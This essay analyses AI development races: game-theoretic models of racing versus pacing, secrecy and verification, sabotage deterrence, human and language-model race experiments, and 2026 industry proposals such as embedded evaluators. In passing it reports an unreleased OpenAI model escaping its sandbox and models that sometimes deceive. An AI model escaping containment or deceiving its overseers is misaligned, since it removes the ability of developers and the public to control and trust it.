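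Racing here means a speed of 1. Pacing means that both firms advance at speed *g*, level with safety, and run no risk.

A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns a profit at each moment of

*e*^(α*A* − β*B*)

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. If both firms advance equally, their profits grow at the rate α − β. One example in the paper sets α at 2, β at 1, *g* at 0.5 and the discount rate at 3, with no fixed unit of time. If the firms discount future profits by 10 per cent a year, one unit of time is 30 years, and profits grow by about 3.3 per cent a year when both race and 1.7 per cent when both pace.

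### Three levels of danger

The hazard may rise during a race, so the paper summarises it as the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety level worth the same to the firms as one with the changing hazard. Two cutoffs determine what the firms can sustain.

| Effective hazard | In the example | As a yearly rate | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Below 1.7% | Only racing |
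| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.7% to 3.3% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Above 3.3% | Pacing, but not universal racing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the case where both firms race with the case where both pace. Racing is faster by 1 − *g*, so profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.5. If the hazard is smaller than that, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by itself. If it goes at full speed, its rival can never get ahead of it, and the hazard is the same as if both had raced, because only the leading capability counts. So when the hazard is below the cutoff, no promise or threat can hold a firm to the slower pace.

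The upper cutoff applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival that will always race. If the leader slows to speed *g* at the safety level, it removes the danger until the rival catches up. It gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, or 1.0, since the rival's progress hurts it either way. When the hazard exceeds that amount, even a short period of safety is worth the lost growth, so it can't be an equilibrium for both firms to race whatever their positions.

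At an effective hazard of 0.9, between the cutoffs, joint pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm per unit of its current profit, 16 per cent more than the 0.345 from joint racing. But suppose one firm is at the safety level and its rival, 0.1 behind, is committed to racing. If the leader paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time (six years on the scale above) and the race resumes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* puts the value of this slowdown to the leader at 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing from the start, so the leader races. If the rival would instead pace once it had caught up, the same slowdown would be worth 0.370 and the leader would choose it. As in a stag hunt, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

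Pacing also has to begin early enough. Suppose the hazard jumps to 0.9 and stays there once capability passes the safety level. Two tied firms already past that level will pause only if safety can catch up within about 3.7 years. If it needs longer, each prefers to keep racing, even though a catastrophe is then certain eventually, because the lost growth and the danger during a pause outweigh the value to them of the safe years afterwards.

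Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier because the slower pace is then closer to full speed, so rivals give up less by keeping to it. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, both well below an effective hazard of 0.9. But an improvement that only made advanced systems less dangerous could have the opposite effect. With *g* still at 0.5, halving the hazard to 0.45 would leave racing as the only stable outcome, much as a partial safety discovery can restart a race in Stafford and colleagues' model.

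### The threat of renewed racing

The simplest way to support pacing is a grim trigger, under which both firms pace until either speeds up, and then both race forever. With a hazard of 0.9 and immediate detection, a firm's payoff is 0.4 if it keeps pacing and 0.345 if it speeds up, so it keeps pacing.

A threat to race works only if the other firm would carry it out. At a hazard of 0.9 it would, because racing is its best response to a rival that races. The same incentive that can trap two firms in a race therefore also makes the threat believable. Above the upper cutoff, the other firm may not carry out the threat, but the leader already has its own reason to slow down.

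For a wide class of profit functions, and as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible if and only if both firms prefer it to joint racing at every later date. The arrangement fails if either firm expects to do better in a race. That firm could be a start-up that expects its profits to grow much faster at full speed, or a company whose leaders think the danger is slight.

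A grim trigger is also risky to rely on, since one false accusation could start a race that never ends. With the profits assumed here, a milder rule works just as well: whichever firm is behind races until it catches up, and then both pace. A firm that breaks away can then expect its rival to race after it, but only until they are level.

### What rivals should know about each other

Both rules require each firm to see what the other is doing. Yet Armstrong and colleagues had found that information could make a race more dangerous. With two teams in their model, where a higher μ makes skill matter more, the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know:

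| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, μ = 1.5** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Enmity 1, μ = 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **Enmity 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes 30 per cent of full precautions, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If it took more, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak. As skill matters more (a higher μ), the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are evenly matched, so secrecy is safer. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information, but they note that openness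 is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are two states' capabilities after subtracting their precautions, the first state wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

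The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. At 0 the winner is random, and as *m* grows the better performer becomes certain to win. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a state that gains 0.1 by dropping a tenth of its precautions raises its chance of beating an equal from 50 to about 65 per cent. When dropping precautions helps less than that, public information is safer, because weak states can see that they are far behind and have little reason to take the risk.

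The missile race of the 1950s illustrates how secrecy can speed up a race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the American air force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. America rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 fits the theory's prediction that rivals speed up when they can see that a race is close. America had been taking its time over its own satellite, then hurried to launch one within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

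They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's tests are just as dangerous as the winner's, some of each state's precautions serve to make its rival's victory safer, which matters little to a state that sees the rival as an enemy. When enmity is 0.9 and no state knows its own or any rival's capability, precautions that were already incomplete fall to 55 per cent of their former level. This is ordinary free-riding, and it makes the race more dangerous in all three information settings.

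*Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats hidden progress differently. It assumes that a firm's internal models become visible to its rival, and start to earn profits and create danger, only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly goes to full speed can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even after the rival starts to race. Below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible at any lag; above the upper cutoff, it is possible at every lag; and between the two, it is possible only up to a maximum lag. The table applies the paper's formula to the example, with a constant hazard above the safety level. Its last column multiplies every rate by ten, which is closer to the speed of the AI business in 2026.

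| Effective hazard | Longest lag | If everything moves ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 3 months | 9 days |
| 0.55 | 15 months | 6 weeks |
| 0.7 | 6 years | 7 months |
| 0.9 | 18 years | 22 months |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. In that case, shortening the lag, such as by letting outside evaluators see internal models, could determine whether an agreement holds. The calculation assumes that unreleased models are harmless, but the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox was unreleased, so a hidden race would endanger outsiders sooner than the game predicts.

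These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable a rival is, then choose their precautions once. They can use this knowledge to decide how much risk to take, but not to reward a rival's restraint. In the game with hidden models, the firms start level and learn how fast a rival is moving while they can still respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information has different effects when rivals can make agreements and base their behaviour on each other's.

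This suggests that AI companies should disclose their conduct before their capability. The one-shot models imply that publishing test scores is risky in a close and decisive race, and in November 2026 those scores put Anthropic and OpenAI almost level. To keep its side of a bargain, a company needs to know whether its rival has begun a large training run. Conduct and capability are hard to separate in practice, because anyone who can check a company's speed will learn a good deal about its models. An inspector who reported only whether the company had kept to the limit would reveal less.

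Even knowledge of conduct can do harm when trust is low. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, the danger comes from advancing the technology, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Each firm also fears that the other is a type that will never stop. Suppose a year of racing carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster, and each firm thinks its rival is only 8 per cent likely to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh find the following, taking their discount rate of 0.1 as a yearly one:

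- If detection takes longer than about 2.3 years on average, rational firms can both stop at an agreed date.
- If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- If it takes less than about 7 months, a firm can afford to stop first and wait for its rival to follow.

When detection is slow, waiting for proof that the other side has stopped means years of extra danger, so each side stops without it. When detection is somewhat faster, waiting is less dangerous, so each side waits for the other and neither stops. Going first becomes attractive only when detection is faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement that relied on a shared stopping date. The numbers are for an extreme case, and with more trust, the middle range in which neither side stops disappears.

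### Two firms, outside safety work and private profits

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers only two firms. A third would make it harder to tell which firm had broken away, and the remaining firms might disagree about how to respond. The problem may be manageable when every firm sees everything immediately. In the earlier game of permanent stopping, the argument that firms halt at a definite point extends to any number of firms, because each one that stops knows the others will see it and follow, but no such result covers several firms with hidden models.

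The fixed rate of safety progress is a stronger assumption, because AI companies do much of the safety research themselves. If firms could raise *g*, each would make it easier for both to keep to a safe pace, and so each would be tempted to leave the work to the other. Safety research may also need access to stronger models, as in some versions of Gan's model, in which case slowing capability would slow safety too. Both firms in the game also know the safety level exactly. Two real companies that disagreed about it could each believe that they were keeping to a safe pace and that the other was racing.

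The firms also care only about their own profits. In the example, a hazard of 1.5 per cent a year is in the range where only racing is stable, although over 40 years it would bring a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe. The paper notes that companies that gave some weight to other people's lives would pace at lower levels of danger. If α is larger than the discount rate and the hazard combined, two firms can sometimes profit more by cooperating to take turns at risky development than by pacing. Companies left to police themselves could therefore settle on a stable arrangement that is still dangerous.

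### Threatening to sabotage a rival

The threat to resume racing does not deter a country that expects to win before anyone can respond. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a different threat. A state that made a bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could covertly interfere with training, launch cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physically attack data centres. The fear of sabotage would lead each side to hold back its own most dangerous work.

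States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and suggests that threats of this kind may arise by default. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal on similar grounds. They argue that no superpower would accept a rival turning a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so the useful question is how to make the urge to sabotage less dangerous.

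Critics doubt both requirements. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard it is to watch a rival's progress. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the AI safety research institute MIRI, adds that there is no clear line to watch. One suggested trigger is fully automated AI research, but AI takes over that work gradually, and each step looks too minor to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* calls this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

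Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a damaged model. The essay notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a secret project would put a country a year ahead, a four-month delay from sabotage would still leave it eight months ahead. In simulated crises that the essay describes, America and China often sabotaged each other and both carried on more slowly. Such delays would give safety researchers more time if the attacks spared their work, but would not deter anyone who wanted to win.

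Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert interference, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes alone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He also argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Neither side attacked during the Cold War because the other could retaliate, which made striking first pointless, while MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first on uncertain evidence. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that one side mistook ordinary research for a bid for dominance and attacked, the chance of an attack within ten years would be about 40 per cent.

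The critics' remedies differ. MIRI's essay would set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see and disrupt more easily. It accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Mazarr would have America and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would protect data centres and other vital systems so that a first strike would gain little. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that neither country could dominate the other at any single moment. If he is wrong, the promise would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. His plan would also do more to prevent war than to slow the race, because he wants America to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind.

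## How people, AI models and companies behave in races

Models of racing assume that rivals weigh the danger, the prize and each other's moves correctly. Evidence on whether people do this comes from an online experiment, a series of role-playing games and the conduct of AI companies in 2026.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 people played a two-player race online, each acting as a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players 2 each, but if their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Each round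 from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which made the average race nine rounds long. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race and how often people chose Unsafe after the first round.

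| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 109 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 103 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 99 points | 56% |

By choosing Unsafe just once against a cautious rival, a player could win the whole prize instead of sharing it, at little risk, so the temptation was strong in every group. But when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, two players who always chose Unsafe did slightly better than two who always chose Safe, so the high share of Unsafe choices in that group is not a sign of recklessness.

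Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent cut the expected earnings from joint racing by three quarters but didn't change how people played. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing that players were not behaving as their model had predicted.

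The rival's last move predicted behaviour much better. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would also choose it more than doubled. A player who otherwise had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe would then have a 70 per cent chance.

The finding in the paper's title is less secure. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The p-value is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. By contrast, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. This could be because habitual risk-takers get into the lead by taking risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of position and of the rival's moves only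 after their predictions had failed, so both effects need a new test.

The experiment also leaves out the hazard externality, because a player's Unsafe choices did not endanger anyone else's earnings. Players could also escape the danger by losing the race. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player could expect 7 points by doing the same, but could keep 16.6 by choosing Safe once and finishing half a step behind. Finishing second would not protect an AI developer from a catastrophe. The experiment does show that a prize for arriving first can lead people to take large risks with their own winnings. It cannot show how much competition contributed to this risk-taking, because nobody played without a rival.

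The players were also unlike the people who run AI companies. They were volunteers from an online recruitment site, 44 per cent of them from South Africa, playing for a few pounds. Executives have more at stake, and they have advisers and months to think.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of the human players.

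| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models played differently in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was higher. This is close to the best strategy, given the payoffs, for two players who expect each other to do the same. The best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's next move was its rival's last move, as it was for people. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but no single factor strongly influenced its choices.

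People varied far more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted about 87 per cent of the human and AI players' records into eleven common patterns of play. People appeared in all eleven patterns, while the two Claude models fell almost entirely into two.

They also rebuilt an evolutionary model from the human experiment, in which players tend to copy whichever strategies earn most. At its main setting, the model predicts Unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 10, 60 and 90 per cent respectively. People's rate of Unsafe choices fell only from 64 to 56 per cent. This is a reason to be cautious about theories in which rivals switch from racing to restraint as soon as the risk crosses a threshold, because real players may respond much more gradually or not notice the threshold at all.

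Instructions changed the models' behaviour more than the risk changed people's behaviour. Pham and colleagues told the models that they represented executives, and used six descriptions of the executives' attitude to risk, from most cautious to boldest. The boldest description produced a share of Unsafe choices 50 to 98 percentage points higher than the most cautious one, depending on the model. A company that let AI agents decide how long to test a system could therefore get very different decisions from small changes in its instructions.

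The averages do not measure how safe each model is, because a model can make plausible moves in a game it does not understand. Pham and colleagues checked understanding most thoroughly in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. When they gave it a card with the arithmetic already done, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 per cent.

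Adding players had no consistent effect. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 83 and 87 per cent of the time. Gan's model predicts faster racing as the number of rivals grows, but these results are a poor test of that prediction because the round payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players.

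### Teams playing governments and companies

Role-playing games are less controlled than experiments but offer more realistic choices. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play, two as the American and Chinese governments and two as technology companies. Each turn, they divide their research effort between capability and safety and choose policies, some in secret. When a team deploys a radically transformative AI, a dice roll, adjusted for the team's safety work, helps decide the outcome.

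The researchers say that few games included agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly, and that defections from them were common, but they give no count of how often teams cooperated. When there was a treaty, the person running the game asked each party in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one well-resourced team did not comply.

No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Many players knew the arguments for caution. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players representing companies often spent their time persuading governments that safety mattered while neglecting it in their own research, then rushed to catch up on safety just before deployment.

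In some games, players paused before anyone had reached the most advanced systems, and those games tended to end better. Cooperation was easiest when a government imposed it by nationalising its companies or forming a partnership with them. It also went better when teams had recognised the danger early, built trust and agreed on ways to verify compliance. Negotiations that began near the end of a game usually failed for lack of time.

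In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system, because it expected to lose its independence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that a good outcome depended critically on a promise that both democratic and non-democratic governments would keep their autonomy. Such a promise reduces the benefit of finishing first, or at least the harm of finishing second. But they doubt that anyone could be sure the winner would honour it.

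In nearly every game, one team stole another's models or research secrets, which undermined leads. Several teams often reached transformative AI in the same turn. A plan to build a long lead and use it to work on safety would have been hard to carry out in these games.

The games are best at showing which problems knowledgeable people run into when they try to cooperate, and they cannot show how often real governments would fail. The three facilitators helped create the game, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They deliberately made AI progress fast so that players would feel its effects, and they filled in their record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Asking each team privately whether it wants to cheat may also prompt it to consider cheating. Players who deployed a dangerous system could lose only a game, and Western players had to guess how Chinese leaders would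 act.

### From the July statement to the September essay

In June 2026, Anthropic offered to join a collective pause, arguing that no single company could manage a problem tied to the pace of competition, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm*. Such a pause would need both America and China, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which treats the proposal as part of a wider company strategy that included defence work and policy advocacy.

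The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. It did not ask for a slowdown to begin, and none of its signatories promised one. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The list had 1,134 entries when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it on 28 July to a page also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Of these, 533 were from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names.

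John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a comment that he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. That aim makes sense in a stag hunt, where each player has to know that the others would rather cooperate. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics accused the signatories of being naive about China and of seeking rules that would favour their own firms. They also asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. One answer, from the theory of races, is that each company might gladly stop if all the others did but lose by stopping alone, though a company that wanted to keep racing could give the same answer.

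AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction create AIs above a specified level of capability. Amodei uses the word differently in his September essay, to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, while training continues. A company could pace its work in this sense without delaying any particular model by a fixed amount.

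Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act on their own and sometimes deceive, so he expects an extra year or two of work on them to reduce the danger greatly. In terms of Gan's model, he believes a month of safety research now removes a much larger fraction of the remaining hazard than it would have three years ago.

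His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. For the last step he lists four possible agreements, which the Associated Press set out from the easiest to the hardest in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*:

1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
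2. tests for dangerous capabilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body;
3. a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves;
4. a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause.

The order roughly follows how much of the prize each side would give up. A developer would lose almost no sales or lead under a ban on helping people make biological weapons, but could lose both under a general limit. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. This is true if both sides slow by a similar amount. If only one does, even a small difference in speed adds up to a large gap, so the third and fourth agreements need much better verification than the first.

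### How rivals and governments answered

Amodei's competitors responded within days. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, replied, "Dario is right." According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautioned that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Altman backed pacing and the evaluators, but Musk did not name any policy.

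Giving these replies required little sacrifice, and a company that meant to take advantage of its rivals' restraint could have said the same. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is better evidence because people can see whether he keeps it.

President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Altman suggested in reply that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize, in effect offering him a private benefit from restraint. Alberto reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

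Amodei's conditions help explain the Chinese reaction. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and to protect American models from theft and unauthorised copying. He regards these measures as a way to slow down without letting China overtake. To Beijing, they look like an offer in which both countries slow down and China also loses its supply of chips. China's rejection of those terms does not show that it would reject a limit that left the gap between the two countries unchanged.

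The two governments did agree on a smaller measure. In a note to his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, so it is among the easiest agreements on his list. It could still help if one country might mistake an accident in the other for an attack.

### Evaluators inside the companies

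Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that has gone furthest. They come from outside organisations such as METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, and have offices, access badges and company laptops. Their job is to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both the finished products and how the company trains its models. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November.

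An evaluator who works inside a company can learn about a large training run months before the public sees the resulting model. If evaluators are allowed to tell someone outside what they have seen, this could shorten the time a company can race in secret. Cooperation depended on the length of that time in the game with hidden models.

One of the main doubts about the scheme is how independent its evaluators can be. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told the Associated Press that until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to, independent auditing remains voluntary and under the companies' control. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to embarrass it. Even a fully independent evaluator can only describe a danger. The company still decides whether to stop, so if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the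 scheme would also need a penalty.

### What has changed since September

Frontier models kept improving after the essay. The best score on the Epoch index rose by roughly two and a half points a month both from June to September and from September to November, so the calls for restraint had no visible effect on the best released model. However, the models behind the later gains were probably well into development before September, and a decision to slow down should take some months to affect releases. Spending takes even longer to change, because OpenAI and Anthropic have signed long contracts for computing power.

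The clearest sign of restraint is Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining by at least six weeks. If its next model arrives that much later, the company would forgo three or four points on the index at the recent pace of improvement. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by five points, so the delay could erase most of a typical lead. The loss might be smaller if the staff Anthropic moved to alignment also find ways to make its models more useful.

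Computing power is a poor measure of whether the industry is slowing. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, so a limit set at that level would not have affected them. But outsiders can measure computing power more easily than capability, so a rule based on capability would depend more on evaluators.

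In his November essay, Amodei called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful developers can make it safe. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit AI self-improvement and pace frontier development. He also repeated his case for a "race to the top", in which a successful company's good practices spread to its competitors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. He considers even the best current safety practices far from adequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can influence others from second place, though less strongly, which weakens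 the argument that it needs to lead.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Well before 2026, companies had made parts of their safety rules conditional on what competitors did. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described the safety of frontier AI as a global public good and said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic has since given up an earlier commitment because, in Kaplan's view, pausing alone would not have helped.

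Such a clause resembles the behaviour of the players who chose Unsafe after their rival did. Whether it is reasonable depends on how the risks combine. If a rival has already released a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a second such model may add little danger, just as a second tenant's candles add little to the danger in Conitzer's flammable house. If the danger is that a company loses control of its own system, a rival's carelessness does not justify its own, because two careless companies are almost twice as dangerous as one.

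The clauses could also discourage a careless release in the first place, because the developer would expect others to relax their safeguards in response. But the least careful developer may welcome its rivals lowering their standards, and a developer that wants to lower its own has a reason to find fault with another's. OpenAI has promised to explain any change publicly, but this limits that temptation only if outsiders can check the explanation.

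### A common rule or protection from competitors

The companies may be asking for regulation because they want a common rule, and each would slow down if the others had to, as in the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Or they may want protection from new competitors, through rules that only established firms can afford.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, takes the second possibility seriously. Amodei has asked the American government to let leading companies coordinate without breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on limiting their output. Gomez objects that a few powerful companies in one country would then decide the standards and the speed for everyone. Cohere competes with them, so he too has an interest in the outcome, but his point about who writes the rules would be right even if every company involved were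 sincere.

The kind of rule a company supported would be better evidence of its motives than its speeches in favour of regulation. A law requiring every developer to spend $50 million a year on testing would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million. A law that applied only to models more capable than any now on sale would bind the leading companies first. Companies that wanted a common rule should accept the second law and support penalties large enough to hurt them, while companies that wanted protection from competitors would prefer the first, with weak penalties and a say in the standards.

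Amodei's stated position on liability fits the common-rule reading. He says complying with new AI laws should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes, and that states should remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees with him on both. The text of the bills a company lobbies for would be stronger evidence than an essay, since "most areas" leaves room for important exceptions.

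The sacrifices companies make before a rule exists are also evidence of their motives. Anthropic has admitted evaluators, reassigned staff and delayed a model. OpenAI paused frontier training after an incident, and Altman said it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. These actions are hard to explain if the companies want only protection. But Anthropic took its first steps while preparing to sell shares, when a reputation for caution could attract investors and a long pause could frighten them. A short delay therefore doesn't show whether a company is worried about the danger or wants to look responsible without giving up much.

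A speed limit that slows every company equally keeps the leader in front, so the leader has a selfish reason to support it. A company that is behind gains from a limit that binds only those ahead of it. Support would therefore be better evidence of unselfish motives if a leader backed a rule that would let others catch up, or if a laggard backed a rule that would keep the companies in their current order. Nobody expressed either kind of support in the replies to Amodei's September essay.

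Anthropic would face a harder test if OpenAI released a clearly better model before January, while Anthropic was still waiting. It would have to end its delay early or risk losing customers. Resuming early would suggest that it can hold back only while its rivals do, which is consistent with wanting a common rule but also with never having meant to lose much. If it kept to the delay while customers left, the delay would be hard to explain as an attempt to gain protection.

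## Policies that change the return to speed

If Anthropic delayed and OpenAI overtook it, Anthropic would have to weigh lost customers against a small reduction in a risk that everyone shares. In Gan's model, a racing developer refuses a month's delay because it counts only part of the hazard and could lose the prize for arriving first. A policy will slow that developer only if it changes one of those reasons or takes away its choice of speed. A government can make developers pay for more of the harm they might cause, shrink the prize, reduce the number of developers or their resources, or limit speed directly.

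### Liability for an unsafe system

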